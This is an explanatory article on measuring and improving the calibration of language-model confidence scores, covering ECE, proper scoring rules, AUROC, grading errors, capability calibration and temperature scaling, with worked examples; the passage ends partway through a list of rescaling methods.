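# Calibration methods for language model predictions

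## What it means for a language model's confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. Weather forecasting gives the everyday example. If a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, and rain falls on about thirty of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. The same test works for a language model, a program that computes how probable pieces of text are and uses those probabilities to write or to classify. Collect the answers that the model gives with 80% confidence, mark them, and about 80% should be correct. As a formula:

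P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

The left-hand side is the share of correct answers among all answers with confidence c. A model is overconfident if this share is below c and underconfident if it is above c. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that no real system satisfies the equation exactly. Researchers can't check it exactly either, because confidence varies continuously and a finite test has hardly any answers with a confidence of exactly 0.8137, for example. They therefore group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size.

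A calibrated model still makes mistakes. When it is 70% confident, it is wrong 30% of the time, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is a different property, called discrimination, and a calibrated model may lack it. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, mentions a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. That forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Similarly, a language model that gets 70% of its questions right and reports 0.7 for each of them is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right.

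Calibration is also a property of a collection of answers, not of a single answer. Dawid counts this as an advantage, since the test needs no "true" probability of rain for a particular Tuesday. But the result depends on which collection is chosen. If wet days tend to follow wet days, a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of rain passes the test over the whole year but fails it on the days after rain. Likewise, a model might give 80% confidence to equal numbers of history and arithmetic answers and get 95% of the history and 65% of the arithmetic right. It would look perfectly calibrated on the combined answers, despite being underconfident in history and overconfident in arithmetic.

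### From token probabilities to a confidence score

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole sequence s, given a question x, is the product of the steps:

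p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 make a sequence with probability 0.68.

A confidence score is easy to obtain when a task has a fixed set of labels. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard setup, in which a language model encodes the text as a list of numbers and a small classifier uses softmax to convert that list into probabilities over the labels alone. For a film review, the output might be 0.85 for "positive" and 0.15 for "negative". The prediction is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence. Because the labels exclude each other, cover every possibility and each stand for one answer, 0.85 can be read as the probability that "positive" is correct. A calibration test checks whether that reading is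 justified.

Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, mainly because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most probable sequence has a probability of 0.5, but the total probability of answering Paris is 0.9. Calculating that total directly would require adding up the probabilities of all sentences with the same meaning, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length.

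Length also lowers an answer's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, even if the longer one only adds a restatement of the question. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this penalty, but Kuhn and colleagues note that doing so assumes long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false.

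Even if every answer had one wording of one length, a language model's probabilities could still fail to match the chance that its answers are correct. A classifier learns from examples marked with the correct label, and its usual training loss is lowest, in expectation, when its probabilities match the true ones. A language model's basic training applies the same kind of loss to text that people wrote, so its probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, and a common mistake can have a high probability. Later training can distort these probabilities further. Hu and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards responses that people prefer, among the things that skew token probabilities.

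### Confidence scores and uncertainty scores

A confidence score is about one answer. It is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that this particular answer to this particular question is correct. An uncertainty score is about the question, or more exactly about how widely the model spreads its probability over all the answers it might give. The usual choice is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers

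Entropy is zero when one answer holds all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out.

Confidence and uncertainty scores can carry different information. Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.6 on each of two questions. On the first, one other answer has the remaining 0.4. On the second, forty other answers have 0.01 each. The confidence is 0.6 both times, but the entropy (with natural logarithms) is about 0.67 for the first question and 2.15 for the second. The two kinds of score carry the same information in the simplest cases, such as when uncertainty is defined as one minus the confidence.

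Researchers can test whether a confidence of 0.6 is calibrated by checking whether about 60% of the answers given that confidence are correct. They cannot do this with an entropy of 2.15, because entropy is not a probability and has no fixed upper limit. They can check whether high entropy goes with wrong answers, but that is a test of discrimination. To turn entropy into a confidence score, they have to fit a conversion on questions with known answers.

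### What the uncertainty may be about

Neither kind of score shows why the model is unsure. It might split its probability evenly between two answers because the outcome is random, as with a fair coin toss. It might also do so because it never properly learned a settled fact, such as which of two towns is a small country's capital, or because the question is ambiguous, as when "apple" could mean the fruit or the company.

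Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in the world or the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More or better training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but no improvement to the model removes aleatoric uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats ambiguity in the input as a separate source. Ambiguity fits neither category well, because a better model still would not know which apple the user had in mind, yet the user could resolve the uncertainty by answering one clarifying question. The survey opens with a more serious example, in which a user asks whether the addictive drug Xanax can be taken for anxiety and the system says yes regardless of how severe the symptoms are.

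Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. According to the survey, the border between them is unclear and they interact inside a working system. One standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to compare the predictions of several separately trained models, but few people can afford to train several large language models. Kuhn and colleagues instead use the total spread from a single model, which doesn't separate the two kinds. Calibration doesn't distinguish them either. A confidence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads and a confidence of 0.5 in a half-remembered capital city are equally well calibrated if each kind of answer is right half the time, though looking something up would help only with the capital.

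### From weather forecasts to language models

Meteorologists used this test decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and compared each group with how often it had rained. The stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies only loosely, so Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. The same paper introduced what is now called the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, which eventually produced very large sets of forecasts to check. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded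 that forecasters can give reliable probabilities, and Dawid, citing them, called experienced forecasters "on the whole, well calibrated".

Weather forecasters' reputation for calibration needs some qualification. In *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim checked about 7 million US rain forecasts from 2008 and 2009 and found most of the stated probabilities miscalibrated. Among the National Weather Service's day-ahead forecasts, only those of 10%, 20% and 90% passed the calibration test. It rained more often than stated when the service forecast a 40% to 80% chance. The test was strict, since a gap of 1.3 percentage points is enough to fail with 10,000 forecasts of 50%. The day-ahead forecasts were still much better than always forecasting the average chance of rain. The Weather Channel introduced one of the faults deliberately by avoiding forecasts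 of 50%, which it thought viewers would take as an admission of ignorance.

Dawid also repeats an older suggestion for dealing with a badly calibrated forecaster. If it rains after only 20% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance of rain, the listener should treat a 30% forecast as 20%. Most methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities are versions of this idea.

Work from 2005 found that neural networks typically give well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two classes. Guo and colleagues, who cite that work, found that this was no longer true. On a set of images in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network of a 2016 design had an ECE of 16.5%. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Across most of their image and text datasets, ECE was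 between 4% and 10%.

Guo and colleagues' explanation for poor calibration starts with the training loss, which falls whenever the network puts more probability on the right label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that later studies confirmed some of these findings.

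BERT and RoBERTa did not fit the pattern when Desai and Durrett (2020) tested them in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. Both models learn from large amounts of general text before they are trained for a particular task. On a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, RoBERTa was right 82% of the time with an ECE of 1.8%, while a far smaller model without that general training was right 47% of the time with an ECE of 6.0%. The smaller model did have the lower ECE on one of the other two tasks. RoBERTa was also less well calibrated on unfamiliar material. On a harder set of sentences, built to exploit the weaknesses of such models, its accuracy dropped to 42% and its ECE rose to 11.9%.

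Model developers have stopped publishing calibration figures. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues reviewed the reports on later models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metric in any of them.

After Desai and Durrett, Xiao and colleagues continued to study classification with fixed labels. They compared 120 combinations of language model, model size, method for adjusting probabilities, and training loss to find which produce a well-calibrated classifier, and they reported ECE. Kuhn and colleagues asked which free-form answers a user should trust. Their score, semantic entropy, measures how spread out a model's answers are across meanings rather than wordings. They judged it by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer ranks as more certain than a random wrong one. They reported no calibration error because a Brier score would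 require the total probability of every way of stating the correct answer, which they considered intractable. Hu and colleagues, however, think one can estimate the probability of each meaning by sampling repeatedly and grouping the answers that mean the same. That would give a confidence score whose calibration could be tested.

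## How to measure whether confidence matches accuracy

Checking a model's calibration takes a set of questions with known answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard measures all need the same two inputs for each answer: a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The procedure has five steps:

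1. Run the model on every question and record each answer with its confidence score.
2. Grade each answer as right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin.
4. Plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. This plot is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's points lie below it and an underconfident model's points lie above it.
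5. Compute one or more summary measures.

### The main measures

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the reliability diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|, summed over the bins

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total.

AUROC measures discrimination:

AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one), with a tie counting as half

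AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence score changes a model's calibration but not its AUROC. AUROC also works for uncertainty scores, such as semantic entropy, once their order is reversed.

The Brier score and the log score respond to both properties. With c for the confidence in an answer and y for its grade (1 or 0), they are:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

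Log score = average of −ln(c) for right answers and −ln(1 − c) for wrong ones

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. They differ mostly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. When the confidence in a wrong answer goes from 0.9 to 0.99, its Brier score rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while its log score doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite log score.

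Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model reports c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is lowest when c = p. Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Under the plain distance |c − y|, a model with a 70% chance of being right would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would do better by exaggerating.

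The Brier score also splits into parts. Group the answers by their exact confidence c_k, and let a_k be the accuracy in each group and a the overall accuracy. Then:

Brier score = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error, but with the gaps squared. The second term, resolution, lowers the score and is large when accuracy differs a lot between groups. The last term depends only on how often the model is right.

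### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each get 70% of their questions right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Model B gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.92 to each wrong one.

Model A's reliability diagram has a single point, exactly on the diagonal. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every answer the same confidence. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

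Model B gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But with ten bins, all its answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1. Their average confidence is 0.969 and their accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is about 0.27. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.92², or about 0.25, which is worse than model A's.

Suppose a developer rescales both models' confidence scores, using a separate set of graded answers (held-out data) to measure accuracy at each confidence level. For model B, every held-out answer with a confidence of 0.99 was right and every one with 0.92 was wrong, so the developer replaces 0.99 with 1 and 0.92 with 0. For model A, all the held-out answers have the same confidence, and 70% of them were right. Any conversion would still give every answer the same number, and 0.70 is already the best choice.

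| | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Model B | 0.27 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Model A, rescaled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Model B, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Real models have nearly the same problem as model A when their confidence scores are close together. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that ECE can be misleadingly low when the scores fall in a narrow range around the model's average accuracy, so it shows a calibration plot next to each ECE.

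Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, go further and argue that nobody should use calibration error to choose between systems. If one system has lower calibration error and the other makes fewer mistakes, those two figures aren't enough to determine which is better. A proper scoring rule is, because it reflects the losses from decisions based on the probabilities. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and withholding any answer incurs a loss of 0.2. Acting is then better only when confidence is above 0.8. A user of model A would withhold every answer, for a loss of 0.20 per question, while a user of model B would act on every answer, for an average loss of 0.30. After rescaling, model B's user would act on the right answers and withhold the wrong ones, for an average loss of only 0.06.

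Ferrer and Ramos would use calibration measures only to help developers decide whether a rescaling step is worth adding. Their preferred measure, calibration loss, is the amount by which rescaling improves the proper score. It is 0 for model A and about 0.25 for model B.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, by contrast, want every benchmark to publish a calibration score next to its main result, and Hu and colleagues make a similar demand. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count the Brier score as a calibration metric. But calibration error gives users information that a Brier score leaves out. Someone who sees model B's confidence scores of 0.92 and 0.99 and can't rescale them needs to know that the scores average 27 percentage points above the model's accuracy.

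The term a(1 − a) makes the Brier score less reliable for comparing models that differ in accuracy. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 had its worst ECE of the languages tested in Chinese, at 41.9%, yet its Brier score there was the second best of the non-English languages. Most of the Chinese answers were wrong and had fairly low confidence, which kept the squared errors small. One remedy is to divide the Brier score by a(1 − a), the score a model would get by always quoting its overall accuracy. Model A then gets 1 and model B gets 1.21, so model B's probabilities before rescaling score worse than that constant would.

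### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on the choice of bins. In the example above, using fifteen bins instead of ten puts model B's 0.92 and 0.99 in different bins and raises its ECE from 0.269 to 0.283. Wide bins can hide much more miscalibration. Suppose a model assigns 0.61 confidence to answers that are right 69% of the time and 0.69 confidence to equally many answers that are right 61% of the time. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the two errors cancel and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

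Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each one contains few answers. If twenty answers each have exactly a 70% chance of being right, their measured accuracy will differ from 70% by about 8 percentage points on average, by luck alone. With 2,000 answers, the average difference is 0.8 points. ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling, and a small test makes a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated.

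Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulation. They built a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores were distributed like those of a real image classifier, drew 200 answers at a time and computed ECE with fifteen equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, ECE was systematically large, although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to show that a correction has worked.

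Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased results than bins of equal width. To set the number of bins, they proposed adding more as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. When they compared ways to choose a rescaling method for each of ten image classifiers, the usual ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and their version did for seven.

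*V-ECE* (2026) describes an estimator that replaces the bins with a fitted function from confidence to accuracy. To get the average absolute gap right, this function only has to indicate correctly whether each confidence is too high or too low, which is easier to learn than the exact accuracy at each confidence.

The number of bins affects ECE less when miscalibration is severe. *Beyond the Final Layer* recomputed Llama 3's ECE on non-English questions with 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins, and the result stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. ECE comparisons are less reliable when the differences and test sets are small. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) compared different amounts of step-by-step reasoning using only 40 to 50 valid answers per condition. Two conditions had ECEs of 0.050 and 0.044, but the first had a standard deviation of 0.049 across repeat runs, so the paper rightly treats them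 as indistinguishable. A simple safeguard is to recompute ECE on many random resamples of the graded answers and report the range.

### Grading errors and answer length

All of these measures depend on correct grades. People can grade a few hundred free-form answers, but for larger tests researchers usually rely on software. Some use a word-overlap score such as ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Others use a second language model to grade the answers.

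A judge's mistakes distort measured accuracy in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write q₁ for the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q₀ for the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, then on average:

measured accuracy = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, a true accuracy of 50% appears as 60%, and a true accuracy of 90% appears as 84%. If the judge's error rates are the same at every level of confidence, a perfectly calibrated model will therefore look underconfident at 0.5 and overconfident at 0.9 on a reliability diagram.

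Solving the formula for θ gives a corrected accuracy, but q₀ and q₁ have to be estimated from answers that people have also graded. Lee and colleagues calculate that in one typical case about 200 such answers are enough to narrow the confidence interval to less than ten percentage points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same error rates for several models can make the worse model appear better.

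*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that grading errors unrelated to the confidence scores add noise and may pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5, but do not favour any method. Errors related to the confidence scores do favour some methods. The main example is answer length. A long answer has a low sequence probability, and it also tends to get a low ROUGE-L score because most of its words are not in a short reference answer. A correct but wordy answer may therefore get both low confidence and a "wrong" grade, which raises the confidence method's AUROC even though the answer was correct.

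Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of grading answers, and the methods' ranking depended on which grading was used. Answer length alone did well as an uncertainty score under word-overlap grading but came last under language-model judges. On a sample of 450 answers, the language-model judges agreed with human graders more than the other grading methods did.

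*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same problem in hallucination detection, where the aim is to flag false answers. One detector used the average token probability of Mistral's answers. On a set of real search questions, its AUROC fell from 0.85 with ROUGE-L grading to 0.58 with a language-model judge. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. Both methods' scores fell much less on answers from a Llama model, so the size of the drop depends on the wording of a model's answers.

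Word-overlap scores also need a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct, and there is no principled way to choose it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied the cut-off for ROUGE-L on trivia questions. Sequence probability looked worse than the other methods when the cut-off was below 0.2 and better than all of them when it was above 0.8.

On this evidence, a language-model judge is the better default, but it isn't safe to use without human checks. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and produces the uncertainty scores, its errors on the two tasks may be correlated, making the method look better than it is.

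### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have more than one correct answer, and if the reference list is incomplete, the grader marks valid answers wrong. Confidence scores based on agreement between repeated answers have a less obvious problem.

Confidence measured by agreement between samples can be too low when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions about headache drugs. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, so agreement gives that answer a confidence of 0.9. Asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, the model answers acetaminophen six times, ibuprofen twelve times and something wrong twice. It is again right in 18 of 20 samples, but agreement gives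 acetaminophen a confidence of only 0.3.

One test used 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one correct answer to 62% on those with six, while its average agreement-based confidence fell from 51% to 36%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so it is at least 0.26 on the six-answer questions.

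To fix this, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of looking at the most common one, so acetaminophen and ibuprofen both count towards the model's confidence. On a mix of all four question types, this gave an AUROC of 0.767, against 0.753 for agreement. They call this better calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination, and they don't show that the sums match the model's accuracy.

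### Rank-calibration for scores that are not probabilities

ECE and the Brier score require confidence to be a probability, so they cannot assess an uncertainty score such as an entropy of 2.15. AUROC can, but it requires every answer to be labeled right or wrong. Huang and colleagues proposed rank-calibration to avoid both restrictions. It requires answers with lower uncertainty to be better on average. Quality can be a graded score, such as partial credit for a summary, so there is no need to choose a cut-off for counting an answer as correct.

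The measure compares ranks. Sort the answers by uncertainty into, say, ten equal groups and compute the average quality of each. The group with the third-lowest uncertainty should have the third-highest quality, because two of the nine other groups should beat it on both counts. If it has only the fifth-highest quality, four groups beat it on quality and two on uncertainty, a gap of 2/9. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average of these gaps. In symbols, where r(u) is the average quality of answers with uncertainty u, and U′ is the uncertainty of another randomly chosen answer:

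RCE = average over U of |P(r(U′) ≥ r(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U)|

Huang and colleagues relate rank-calibration error (RCE) to ordinary calibration when answers are graded right or wrong. If a score's RCE is zero, it can be converted into a calibrated confidence by a function that preserves the order of the scores, or reverses it for an uncertainty score. Any calibrated confidence also has an RCE of zero. A continuous score that is unrelated to quality has an RCE of 1/2.

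A score can have a low RCE and still not be useful. Models A and B both have an RCE of zero by the formula, because a constant score never puts answers in the wrong order. A score would also have an RCE of zero if accuracy rose steadily from 69% to only 71% as uncertainty fell, even though such a score would barely help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. RCE, like ECE, therefore needs to be paired with a measure of discrimination.

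### One response or the model's ability

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The probability that a particular answer is right can therefore differ from the probability that the model will get the question right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use "response calibration" for how well confidence matches the first probability and "capability calibration" for how well it matches the second. The second probability is the model's expected accuracy on the question, meaning the share of its responses that would be correct over infinitely many attempts. The two probabilities are the same for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

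Suppose a model solves an algebra problem on 60% of its attempts, but its current response contains an obvious slip. A good confidence score for this response might be 0.05, while a good score for the model's capability on the problem is 0.60. Someone deciding whether to use the response needs the first score, and someone deciding whether to let the model try four more times needs the second. The chance of at least one success in those four attempts is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. Using 0.05 instead of 0.60 would give 19%.

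The Brier score exists in both versions. For response calibration, it compares confidence with the grade of one response. For capability calibration, it compares confidence with the expected accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that the two differ by exactly the variance of the grades:

capability Brier score = expected response Brier score − average variance of correctness

In the algebra example, a confidence of 0.60 has a capability Brier score of 0 but an expected response Brier score of 0.24, all of it due to the randomness of the responses. Capability calibration is also stricter than ordinary calibration in that it has to hold for each question, not just across a group. If model A always solves the same 70% of the questions and never solves the rest, its constant confidence of 0.70 has an ECE of 0 but a capability Brier score of 0.21.

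Yang and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters by predicting how often a model would solve mathematics problems within a given number of attempts. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on whether a single response was right had a mean squared error of 0.054 for one attempt and 0.154 for 64 attempts. A small predictor trained on expected accuracy had errors of 0.047 for one attempt and 0.013 for 64.

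Testing capability calibration takes a lot of work because it requires estimating the expected accuracy for every question. Yang and colleagues sampled and graded 100 responses per question, which still leaves a standard error of up to five percentage points on each estimate.

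## Calibrating a classifier: the Xiao et al. (2022) comparison and rescaling methods

A text classifier is the simplest case for calibration, because softmax already gives it one probability per label. Calibrating it means making those probabilities match its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues compared four choices that affect calibration: the pre-trained language model, its size, the method for adjusting its probabilities (the "uncertainty quantifier") and the training loss. Earlier studies had mostly varied one of these on one or two models.

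Xiao and colleagues call each combination a pipeline. They selected 120 of the 750 pipelines possible across three tasks, and varied the loss for only one small model.

### Three tasks, each with a shifted test set

The five language models were BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. All are encoders, which turn text into numbers for a classifier and do not write replies. The base versions have 109 to 140 million parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training), and the large versions have 335 to 350 million. Each task had two test sets, one similar to the training data and one from a different source. A difference between the data a method is fitted on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

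| Task | Labels | Training examples | Familiar test set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive or negative? | 2 | 25,000 | IMDb film reviews | Yelp restaurant reviews |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 3 | 392,702 | MNLI, several kinds of speech and writing | SNLI, image captions |
| Which continuation of a sentence is most plausible? | 4 | 73,546 | SWAG | HellaSWAG, a version designed to be hard for models |

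Xiao and colleagues ran each experiment with six random seeds and computed expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal-width bins. Every test set had at least 4,900 texts, so chance should have little effect on the results.

They also used two indirect measures. The reversed pair proportion (RPP) counts the pairs in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one, and divides by the square of the number of answers. Xiao and colleagues treat it as an implicit test of calibration, but it measures a mixture of discrimination and accuracy. If a is the accuracy and no two answers have equal confidence, then:

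RPP = a(1 − a) × (1 − AUROC)

A classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.8 has an RPP of 0.018. One with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9 has a worse RPP of 0.021, even though its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better. A classifier that gives every answer the same confidence gets a perfect 0, because no pair is reversed.

The other indirect measure is out-of-domain detection, which Xiao and colleagues used only to compare losses. This method flags a text as unfamiliar if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, which is set high enough to flag 95% of the shifted texts. The score is the share of familiar texts that are also flagged, so lower is better. But a classifier that is equally accurate on familiar film reviews and unfamiliar restaurant reviews should be equally confident about both, and it would then wrongly flag about 95% of the film reviews. Xiao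 and colleagues found high false-alarm rates on the sentiment and inference tasks and suggested this as an explanation.

### Which language model, and how large

All five base models were less well calibrated on the shifted test sets, and their ranking was similar across tasks. ELECTRA always had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE, and it also made the fewest mistakes. BERT had the highest ECE on in-distribution text. It was pre-trained on 16 gigabytes of text, compared with 85 to 161 for the others, so Xiao and colleagues suggest that more pre-training text may improve calibration. XLNet's ECE rose most under distribution shift.

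Xiao et al. suggest that ELECTRA's result comes from its pre-training task. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa learn by predicting words hidden behind a mask symbol. ELECTRA reads text in which another model has replaced some of the words, and learns to identify the replacements. It therefore never trains on text full of mask symbols, and it learns from every word. This is only a hypothesis, because Xiao et al. lacked the resources to pre-train models themselves. The existing models also differ in training text and design, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the task.

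On familiar text, the large models had slightly higher ECE than the base models in the sentiment and inference tasks, but clearly lower ECE in the common-sense task. On shifted text, they were better calibrated in all three tasks. They also made fewer mistakes on both kinds of text, so Xiao and colleagues recommend the large models to anyone who has the resources to run them.

Part of the advantage on shifted text may come from accuracy alone. If an overconfident model gets more answers right while its confidence stays the same, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks. In line with this, Xiao and colleagues found that pipelines with lower error rates on shifted text tended to have lower ECE there too.

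### Temperature scaling step by step

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax:

p(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the scores for three labels are 4, 1 and 0. With T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The top label is the same, but its confidence has dropped by 20 percentage points. A T below 1 raises the top label's confidence, which reaches 0.997 at T = 0.5.

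Because dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in order, temperature scaling never changes the predicted label or the accuracy. Developers choose T on held-out examples with known labels by minimizing the average log loss, −ln p(right label). Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a simple condition:

average of Σ_k p(label k) × z_k = average raw score of the right label

The left-hand side is the correct label's expected raw score under the classifier's own probabilities. If the classifier is overconfident, this expected score is too high, and raising T lowers it. Suppose every held-out text has label scores of 4, 1 and 0, and the labels with those scores are correct 74%, 16% and 10% of the time. The correct label's average score is then 0.74 × 4 + 0.16 × 1 = 3.12. The expected score is 3.79 at T = 1 and 3.11 at T = 2, so the best temperature is about 2.

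Guo and colleagues, who introduced this use of temperature, found that a standard optimizer can find T in ten iterations, which take a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of their 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tried matrix scaling, a more flexible method that multiplies the scores by a fitted matrix. This raised the same network's ECE to 25.5%, because a matrix for 100 classes has far too many parameters to fit on a small held-out set. When they used a separate multiplier for each class instead, the fitted multipliers were nearly identical. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was mostly uniform overconfidence.

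Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out examples used to fit T come from the same distribution as the examples the model later classifies. A single T also cannot correct errors that go in opposite directions. If a model is underconfident on history questions and overconfident on arithmetic, any change to T that improves calibration on one makes it worse on the other.

When there are more than two labels, temperature scaling can change which of two answers has the higher confidence. For example, suppose a classifier gives one text the scores 2.2, 0, 0 and 0, and another the scores 1, 0, −10 and −10. At T = 1, its confidence is 0.75 for the first text and 0.73 for the second. At T = 2, it is 0.50 and 0.62, because the other three labels all gain probability in the first text. This can't happen with two labels, so AUROC stays the same.

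### Dropout, ensembles and variational layers

The other three uncertainty quantifiers average several sets of probabilities. If a text gets 0.99, 0.60 and 0.90 for the same label from three versions of a classifier, the average is 0.83. Averaging lowers confidence most where the versions disagree, so it can treat texts differently in a way that a single temperature cannot. The methods differ in how they produce the versions:

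- **MC dropout.** Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. MC (Monte Carlo) dropout keeps it on during prediction. Xiao and colleagues ran each text through the network ten times and averaged the results.
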